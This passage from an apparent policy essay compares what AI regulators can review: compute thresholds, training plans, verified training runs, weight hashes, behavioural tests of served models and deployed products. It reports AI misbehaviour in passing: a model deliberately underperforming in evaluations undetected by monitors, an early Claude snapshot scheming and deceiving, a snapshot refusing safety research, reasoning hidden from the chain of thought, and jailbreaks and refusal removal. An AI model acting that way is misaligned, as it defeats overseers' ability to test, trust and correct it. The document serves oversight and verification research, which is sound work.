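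A first filter can misclassify some models if other rules can correct the errors. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model above the compute threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. To avoid covering too few models, an early version of California's SB 1047 also included those that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The final version dropped that test and added the $100 million minimum to avoid covering too many.

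I think o1-mini is a strong argument against using compute as the only trigger, but a weaker one against using it at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass today's thresholds, and they say nobody has yet devised a better trigger based on a property of the model. A regulator could use the threshold to decide which projects to ask about early, and tests of the trained model to decide how worried to be. It would still need another way to find small, capable models from companies that never cross the threshold.

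### Approval before training

Some researchers want governments to do more than receive a reported figure. Belfield describes how requirements could gradually expand from the reporting duties of 2024. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case for the training itself, and eventually need approval to begin. Belfield compares this with the approval regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

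Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) works out such a scheme in detail, using the certification of aircraft types as the main model. It would apply to models planned for more than 10^26 FLOP. Before training, the company would apply to a federal regulator for a "Training Authorization". The application would have five parts:

- the architecture, training data and planned deployment
- a timeline, with the number of operations for each stage of training
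- estimates of how well the model will perform at various checkpoints
- safety measures to use during training
- the security of the data centres and of everyone with access.

The checkpoint estimates matter most. The company must give each one a tolerance range and justify it with evidence such as results from earlier models. It tests the checkpoints during the run, and if a result falls outside its range, the company must revise its later estimates and the regulator may demand better security. The regulator could also pause training, for example if the model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through and was still expected to improve a lot. Estimating too low risks a pause, but the company also has a reason not to estimate too high, because it would then pay for security it doesn't need.

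Unlike the EU notification, this gives the regulator a written forecast that can turn out to be wrong. An aircraft maker likewise has to predict a test result before the test. A drawback is that plans can change. The K2 Team revised its planned batch size and later its data mix, and a company under Salvador's scheme would need to know whether such changes require a new authorization.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation fits the risks of frontier AI poorly if governments apply it simplistically, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Salvador proposes to address this difficulty by regulating the model but not the applications that people build on it. The regulator would still see a plan first, then a series of checkpoints and finally a finished model, and would have to decide how far its approval of the plan applies to the rest.

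### What a plan can predict

The estimates in such an application would rest mainly on scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to many smaller training runs, that relate a model's average prediction error to its size and the amount of data it is trained on. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that they let companies forecast roughly how well a pre-training run will go before they pay for it.

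The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and P and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Other data and architectures give different constants.

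For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens. With ten times the computation, split evenly between a larger model and more data, the loss falls to about 1.86, or 6.5 equally likely tokens. A developer can forecast this drop with some confidence, but it doesn't show whether the larger model can find a flaw in a web browser.

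Forecasts of particular abilities have a mixed record. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and the pass rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth. But on a test called "hindsight neglect", performance had worsened as models grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. It also found that small changes to an experiment could completely change the scaling pattern.

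An average over many tasks is usually easier to forecast than any single task, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. A safety reviewer mostly cares about a few specific abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and these are the hardest to forecast. Salvador acknowledges that methods for predicting abilities from loss may miss new ones, and would accept wide tolerance ranges for particularly novel models, so a model could have abilities nobody expected and still stay within its range.

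These formulas also describe only pre-training, so they are little help in predicting what reinforcement learning will add or how the model will perform when given tools and hours to work on a problem. This gap was smaller when developers used nearly all their computation for pre-training. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and said many observers expected the share to grow.

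### Checking that the run took place as described

Developers currently supply the compute count themselves. The Commission asks the provider for its best judgement and a record of its assumptions. Outsiders rarely have a figure to check, and Islam and Zaman found this was so even for open models.

A verifier could check a run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer would give the verifier a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used to reach it, so that the developer couldn't rewrite the record later. Afterwards, the verifier would pick some stretches between checkpoints at random. For each, it would load the starting checkpoint, including the state of the training algorithm, feed in the recorded data and check whether training again produces the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues set out an early version of this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

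How much training a verifier must repeat depends heavily on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. The K2 flagship's pre-training took 450,000 steps, with a checkpoint about every 250, dividing the run into about 1,800 stretches. If someone had falsified a twentieth of the record, a verifier would need to repeat about 60 stretches, or around 3 per cent of the run, for a 95 per cent chance of hitting a false one. But the team usually kept only one checkpoint for every 5,000 steps, which leaves 90 much longer stretches. For the same chance, the verifier would have to repeat between 40 and 50 of them, close to half the run. A regulator that wants to check a run this way has to ask for the checkpoints before training starts.

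Rerunning a stretch of training won't reproduce the original result exactly, because large clusters can add numbers in a different order each time and the rounding errors build up. The verifier has to allow some difference, and a forger can try to hide changes within that margin. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed an additional check that takes less computation. A model briefly fits its most recent training data a little too well, so a genuine checkpoint should do better on the data it was just trained on than on data it hasn't seen. They reported that their methods caught every known attack on proof-of-learning, though their language models were far smaller than frontier ones.

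Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat. The model generates its own training data as it attempts tasks, sometimes with tools or websites that will respond differently next time. The verifier would need a record of every attempt, and would have to trust that record or check it separately.

Even a perfect check of the declared run can't rule out an undeclared one. Belfield describes Shavit's proposal for detecting undeclared runs, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Belfield would later add inspections to make sure that nobody has tampered with the chips.

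All of this is some way from routine use. Salvador lists better tracking and detection of compute among three urgent recommendations, and describes enforcement as still hard despite a lot of research. SB 53 does a little to encourage verification. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

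### The plan and the run under the three tests

A training plan gives a rough idea of how a model will compare with earlier ones. It reveals much less about what the model will refuse or how it will act as an agent, since those depend largely on post-training. The planning stage is also the only time a reviewer can require better security before there is anything to steal. Records of the run are more informative if they include test results from checkpoints. A run that keeps beating its forecasts is a warning that the developer doesn't understand the model well.

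A reviewer can't match a released model to a training plan from the plan alone, because the plan doesn't determine the weights. A verified record of the training run could link the declared data and computation to one particular weights file, and the reviewer could then compare that file's hash with the hash of the weights in use. An unverified log supports a match only as far as the reviewer trusts the company.

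**Detecting changes.** During training, a reviewer can use the plan as a configuration baseline and ask about any departure from it. After training, the total computation is a very insensitive measure of change. Fine-tuning the company's 500-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one three-millionth of the computation used in pre-training. The total in the company's notification, to two significant figures, would stay the same. Researchers have removed trained refusals from models using far less data than 10 million tokens.

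## Checkpoints and final weights

A single weights file is the closest thing to a frozen design that a company could hand over. In the strictest form of review based on weights, a reviewer tests one file, records its cryptographic hash, and treats any file with a different hash as unreviewed.

### What a hash fixes

SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters. It cuts the file into 64-byte blocks and mixes them one at a time into a running value, which is the hash once the last block is mixed in. The K2 flagship's 758 gigabytes would make about 12 billion blocks.

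Changing one bit of the input to the mixing flips about half the bits of the running value. Every later step starts from the altered value, so a change anywhere in the file affects the final hash. For example, flipping the last bit of one weight in the K2 flagship, at two bytes per weight, would alter that weight by less than 1 per cent and leave about 379 billion others unchanged. This would almost certainly have no measurable effect on behaviour, but the hash would look completely different. Finding another file with the original hash by trial and error would take around 10^77 attempts, so a reviewer can safely assume that two files with matching hashes are identical.

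Saving the same weights in another format or splitting them across more files also changes the hashes, even though the model is the same. Hashing only the weights, on the other hand, misses changes to the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) or to the file describing the network's layout, and these can alter behaviour too. The reviewer therefore needs to hash the whole set of files in an agreed format. The reviewer can do this with a hash tree, hashing each part separately and then hashing the results together in pairs until only one is left. The final hash identifies the whole set, and comparing the earlier ones shows which part changed.

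A company can publish a hash of its model's weights because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes such a hash as a public commitment to a model. Once the hash is public, the company can't pass off a different file as the original. A system card could include the hash of each snapshot that testers used and of the released snapshot, so that readers could see whether they were the same.

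### The versions a reviewer may meet

A hash identifies a version, but a reviewer still has to choose which version to test. Four are common, and they suit different questions.

| Version | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Is the model on course for a dangerous ability, and does it need better security now? | Whatever later training changes, especially refusals and skill as an agent |
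| Reduced-refusal version | What could people do with the model if they got past its refusals? | How hard it is to get past them |
| Release candidate | How do the weights that the company intends to release behave? | Whether the company trains them further before launch |
| Compressed serving version | How do the weights behave at the precision that users get? | How the full-precision file would behave if someone stole it |

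Testers use the reduced-refusal version because when a model declines to help design a pathogen, they don't learn whether it could have helped. A reviewer of dangerous abilities wants to know this because someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, and a user may find a jailbreak. Developers sometimes give such versions to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

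A model can comply with every request and still not do its best. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring in tests, it found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. The result doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted, but it does make a low score from a reduced-refusal version weaker evidence than it used to be. A reviewer could train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether the score jumps, but that requires access to the weights or a developer willing to do the training.

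A reduced-refusal version is also a different file from the one users get. The developer can make it by leaving out part of the safety training or by adding training that removes refusals. Crude retraining can damage other abilities. The reviewer should ask how the developer made it and run ordinary benchmarks on both versions to check that their abilities are similar.

### When testers had a different version

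Several times, developers have released a model that differed from the one outsiders tested, and they have given quite different explanations. According to OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, external red-teamers and the company's own tests for dangerous abilities used a "near-final checkpoint", while some other safety tests used the released version. OpenAI described the changes between the two as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, on the same base model, and judged that the earlier results still applied. In aviation terms, it classed the change as minor. That may well have been right, but outsiders had only the company's description to judge by.

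The change mattered more for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, explaining that the snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt and that it had since largely fixed the problem. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the final model behaved much like other recent models. Readers therefore had outside evidence of scheming and deception in the snapshot, but only Anthropic's evidence that the final model had improved.

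An earlier version of a model can be stronger than the released one. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with much more computation. When ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the released o3 in April 2025, it scored 53 per cent at the medium reasoning setting. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. Some of the gap probably came from differences in how much computation each version used per answer. Meta caused similar confusion that month by submitting a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The released version ranked far lower.

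The UK's AI Security Institute ran into the same issue with Claude Opus 4.5. It tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research in 270 scenarios set inside a simulated AI company, according to AI Tech Connect. The institute reported no confirmed sabotage, but it found that the snapshot often refused to work on safety research. Refusals are among the easiest behaviours to change in post-training, so readers should be most cautious about applying that finding to the released model. The institute did label the snapshot as a preview in its results.

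These cases suggest that whenever the versions differ, a developer could at least publish a hash of each, a description of the training in between, and new results from the tests whose results are most likely to have changed. Rerunning every test would often be impractical, since outside evaluators may get only a few weeks and companies keep training until shortly before launch. But rerunning a small random sample of the original tests takes little time, and a large shift in its results would be a reason to repeat the rest.

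### Queries, internal signals and weights

Reviewers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With **query access**, a reviewer sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that it can't is much harder, because the reviewer may have missed a prompt that works. The company can also see the reviewer's queries unless it agrees not to look, and it controls which version of the model answers them.

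Internal signals give the reviewer evidence beyond the model's behaviour. The most accessible is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, are another. A reviewer who sees only that a model completed a task safely can't tell whether it did so because it recognised a test. The written reasoning, or a pattern in the activations, may show that this was the reason.

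Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what appears there. If more of the reasoning happens inside the network, reviewers will need tools that read the activations directly.

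Anthropic's interpretability team, which Lindsey writes for, spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how the components interact. This has proven difficult, and the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

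Partial methods have had more success. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reviewer could use such tools to look for hidden reasoning in particular cases, such as a suspicious test result, but they can't provide the equivalent of a stress calculation for a wing.

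Full access to the weights lets a reviewer do things that no set of queries allows. The reviewer can retrain the model to remove refusals rather than depend on the developer's version. The reviewer can also calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, which speeds up the search for jailbreaks, and can hash the files. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general case for such access.

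Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. They propose four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the second adds more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. One of the paper's suggestions for protecting secrets is to let a few members of the audit team see sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Hashing a weights file would suit that arrangement well, because the reviewer can leave with only the hash.

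### Testing a service from outside

Once a model is in service, users see only the text it produces. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers get. Outsiders can't hash the weights file on a company's server, so they compare the model's behaviour instead.

The best-known test comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It needs samples from two sources: a trusted copy of the model, and the endpoint under test, meaning the address where a provider serves the model. The tester sends the same prompts to both, with the randomness of the model's answers left on, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from each source. Two answers to one prompt get a similarity score, which is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test then calculates:

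D = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be near zero. Suppose trusted answers agree with each other at 12 positions on average and the endpoint's answers agree with each other at 14, but answers from different sources agree at only 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To judge whether a D of 6 is too large to be chance, the tester repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and counts how often their D is at least 6.

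Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 per cent. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own model's text.) The test usually detected fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training used computer code and the test used passages from Wikipedia, so a change made for one purpose tends to show up elsewhere. In these trials, it always detected swaps between unrelated models, and it detected swaps between closely related Llama models about three-quarters of the time. It often missed a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

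In the summer of 2024, they then bought answers from 31 commercial endpoints at nine providers, all serving Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, and eleven did. One provider's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

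A failure shows that the answers differ, but not why. The provider might have compressed the model, misapplied a setting or fine-tuned the weights. Only two of the nine providers disclosed optimisations that would change a model's answers. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a provider that switched models on 1 per cent of requests would probably go undetected. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send those to the genuine model.

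The 2024 test is also expensive to run continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a cheaper signal, available on endpoints that report the probability of each possible next token. Its method requests a single token and checks whether the probabilities drift. Tracking an endpoint this way costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues, and in the paper's trials the method was better at telling changed models from unchanged ones. It ran hourly on 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with open weights, whose users might expect stability. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they couldn't share details.

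Many endpoints don't report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead uses "border inputs", prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the weights can shift the model toward one of them, so the tester only has to count how often each token appears. The method is as accurate as those that use probabilities, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that reads only text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by the distribution of their one-token answers to an everyday question. A provider would find it hard to detect such a question and treat it differently.

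Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare the service with. They can compare the service's answers with its past ones, which reveals a change but not whether the service started with the reviewed model. A reviewer could solve this during the review by collecting a few hundred answers from the tested weights and keeping the prompts and answers secret. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a related method in which a trusted auditor holds secret material and checks the model's identity from the summaries of its reasoning that users see.

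### Records the provider has to supply

Much stronger checks are possible if the provider cooperates. A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider reveals the seed, a checker with the same weights can rerun the request and should get the same tokens, except occasionally where rounding changes the choice between tokens that were nearly tied. *DiFR* (2025) describes this approach and contrasts it with tests like that of Gao and colleagues, which only compare overall patterns of answers.

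Providers can also send fingerprints of the activations, which the checker compares with those from a rerun. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), some of these schemes would let a provider write any text it liked, run it through the genuine model afterwards and send the matching fingerprints. Under those schemes, matching fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text.

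Unlike both of these approaches, cryptographic proofs don't require the checker to have the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first commits to a set of weights by publishing a short value that depends on all of them. For each response, it then produces a zkSNARK, a compact proof that shows a computation ran correctly without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. A reviewer who had handled the weights could confirm that the commitment was to the reviewed file, and every valid proof afterwards would link a response to that file.

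The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip. In 2022, a leading system needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier thousands of times smaller than Maverick.

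Proving a response still took about 72 times as much chip time as generating it normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. But a provider could be required to prove only one response in a thousand, chosen at random after it had answered, which would add roughly 7 per cent to its chip time. Someone who swapped the model on 1 per cent of requests would then have a 95 per cent chance of being caught after about 300 proofs, which a large service would reach after 300,000 requests. Anthropic won't promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match, so somebody has to check that by hand.

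The same kind of proof can cover test results. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* describes attestations that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on public data. A company could attach one to its system card to show that the committed weights achieved the score, but readers would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

Signed records are cheaper. A company can sign a statement giving the hash of the weights on its servers. This makes the company accountable if the statement is false but doesn't prove that it is true. Some processors can provide stronger evidence by running software in a protected area, measuring what they have loaded and signing the result with a key built into the chip. An outsider can check that signature against the chip maker's records without trusting the AI company.

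Those keys have to stay secret on machines that the AI company or its cloud provider physically controls. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with access to a server's memory hardware extract secrets from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the signing keys. Chip signatures are probably enough to catch carelessness and most outside attackers, but a reviewer worried about deception by the company itself would also want hardware inspections or occasional cryptographic proofs.

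### How far the weights can serve as the design

The case for reviewing weights is that they are exact and that reviewers can copy and test them. Two reviewers in different countries can run the same experiment on the same file and debate the results, which they can't do with a live service that changes every few weeks. If a problem emerges a year later, investigators can reload the file and look for the cause.

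Copying is also the main danger, since anyone who takes a copy has the model. After determining that Astra might reach its highest level of cyber capability, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, tightened access to them and paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. It would be odd for a regulator to demand a copy of such a file for its own computers, which may be less secure. Testing on the developer's machines avoids the need for a copy but again raises the question of which model is answering.

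Under the three tests, weights predict behaviour much better than a training plan does because a reviewer can run them. The predictions still rely on sampling, with some help from internal signals. Weights are also the best candidate for matching. Anyone can check a downloaded open model in minutes, but checking a closed service requires the provider's cooperation or a statistical test that may miss small differences.

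**Detecting changes.** A hash can't show which changes matter. A reviewer could use the distance D to sort them, but only roughly, because Gao and colleagues found a moderate link between distance and differences in accuracy on a coding test. A model could also answer ordinary prompts almost exactly as before but no longer refuse a request where refusal matters. A new hash is therefore best treated as a reason to rerun the tests most relevant to safety. An unchanged hash can also mislead, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same one.

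## The deployed product: prompts, safeguards and tools

Unless an AI company publishes its model's weights, almost everyone outside the company uses the model only through the deployed product, which adds prompts, safeguards and other software to the weights. The main argument for reviewing the product is that the company can make it more or less dangerous in minutes, without further training.

Ansari argues more broadly that scaffolds add ability after training and that compression lets strong models run on consumer hardware. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so a review of one model may miss much of what the whole system can do.

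### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X, so outsiders can see within hours when its behaviour changes. On 14 May 2025, it began replying to posts on unrelated subjects with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by VentureBeat, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

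xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised extra checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. It wasn't always clear which answers came from which change. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that May, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the new prompt was responsible.

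The July incident was worse. On 6 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Late on 7 July, it updated code that feeds into the bot, and the next day Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the line on 8 July. In an apology four days later, the company instead blamed the code update. It said the update had brought back old instructions, including one to reply like a human and one to reflect the tone of the post, which led Grok to echo the extremist posts it was answering. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI said the problem was independent of the underlying language model.

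If xAI's account is right, the weights didn't change in either incident, so a check of their hash would have found nothing wrong. The weights may still have mattered, because another model given those old instructions might have refused to copy an extremist's tone. A reviewer could test this by running several models with the same prompt. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders notice the line that xAI added on 6 July, but a published prompt doesn't show any text that other code adds before the prompt reaches the model.

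### Memory, thinking time and attempts

The software around a model can also change how capable it is. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC Prize's standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

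The choice of setup can change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on the standard setup, scoring about 80 per cent. But Astra leads by 100 to 97.72 in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't separate the two setups.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of thinking effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

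| Thinking effort | Standard setup: score and cost | Adapted setup: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, a process called compaction condenses it.

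More thinking raised the score a lot on the standard setup, although Astra scored twice as high with no thinking as with a little. On the adapted setup, more thinking made almost no difference. Every adapted run also cost less than the cheapest standard run, so a regulator that used spending on computation to estimate ability would have ranked the two setups in the wrong order.

About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had pointed out the effect of memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI staff were surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored only 7.8 per cent. They found that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3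 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use both settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups.

A standard setup makes sense for comparing companies' models, but a safety reviewer mostly wants to know what customers can do with the product, and the adapted setup is closer to that. A defender of reviewing weights could fairly reply that Astra's weights had the ability all along and the standard setup failed to bring it out. But this makes the weights reviewer's job harder, because finding the limits of the weights requires guessing the best scaffold anyone might build, whereas a product reviewer can start with the one the company ships.

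Access to tools matters too. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and model the guards' patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

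The effect of repeated attempts is easier to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the gains can still be large. Brown and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that an open coding model solved 15.9 per cent of a set of software problems with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250.

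Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked. An attacker finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, while someone following instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to discover that the instructions were wrong. A review that allows one attempt per task will therefore probably understate cyber risk by more than biological risk.

### One set of weights with different safeguards

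Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched together in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* cites an Anthropic engineering post that describes the safeguards as a configuration applied when the model runs, separate from the weights. The two products therefore appear to share their weights. Someone with access to both could check this by using Gao and colleagues' test to compare their answers to harmless prompts.

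Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones.

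Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. Anthropic calls this version Mythos 5 in some places in its announcement and Fable 5 in another, so a reviewer can't tell from a product's name which safeguards are running.

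Some test results carry over from one product to another. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. This seems reasonable, because most Fable 5 sessions never switch to Opus 4.8.

Results on misuse don't carry over, because they depend on the classifiers. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Anthropic ran these evaluations with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests rather than pass them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure the classifiers alone, but ordinary users get Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together, and some of them will try to evade the safeguards.

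Anthropic tested evasion separately. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

A reviewer who looked only at the weights would have to reach one verdict for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the weights could help with a serious cyberattack, refusing permission would also keep the model from people who defend against such attacks. A reviewer who looked at each product separately could approve Mythos 5 for vetted defenders and Fable 5 for everyone. Neither approval would address the risk of the weights being stolen, since a thief wouldn't have to run the classifiers.

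### Several models behind one name

Fable 5 hands over only requests its classifiers flag. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, routinely chose between models. In ChatGPT, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed and whether the user asked for careful thought. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand. Smaller models replaced both once a user reached the usage limit.

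The router could change the product even when the models stayed the same. It failed for part of launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. In September, OpenAI said it would start routing some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which gave the router a safety role. Wired reported in December that OpenAI had removed automatic routing for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan.

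Suppose the fast model gives a harmful answer to 4 per cent of a reviewer's test requests and the reasoning model to 1 per cent. If the router sends half of those requests to each, the product's rate is 2.5 per cent. If a later update sends 90 per cent of them to the fast model, the rate rises to 3.7 per cent, even though neither model has changed.

An attacker who learns what kind of wording reaches the fast model can aim for the full 4 per cent. A reviewer therefore needs results for each model as well as for the whole product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported the models separately. The reviewer also needs to know which model produced each answer. Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 has taken over from Fable 5, and reviewers could ask other companies for the same.

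### Frequent changes, customers and published weights

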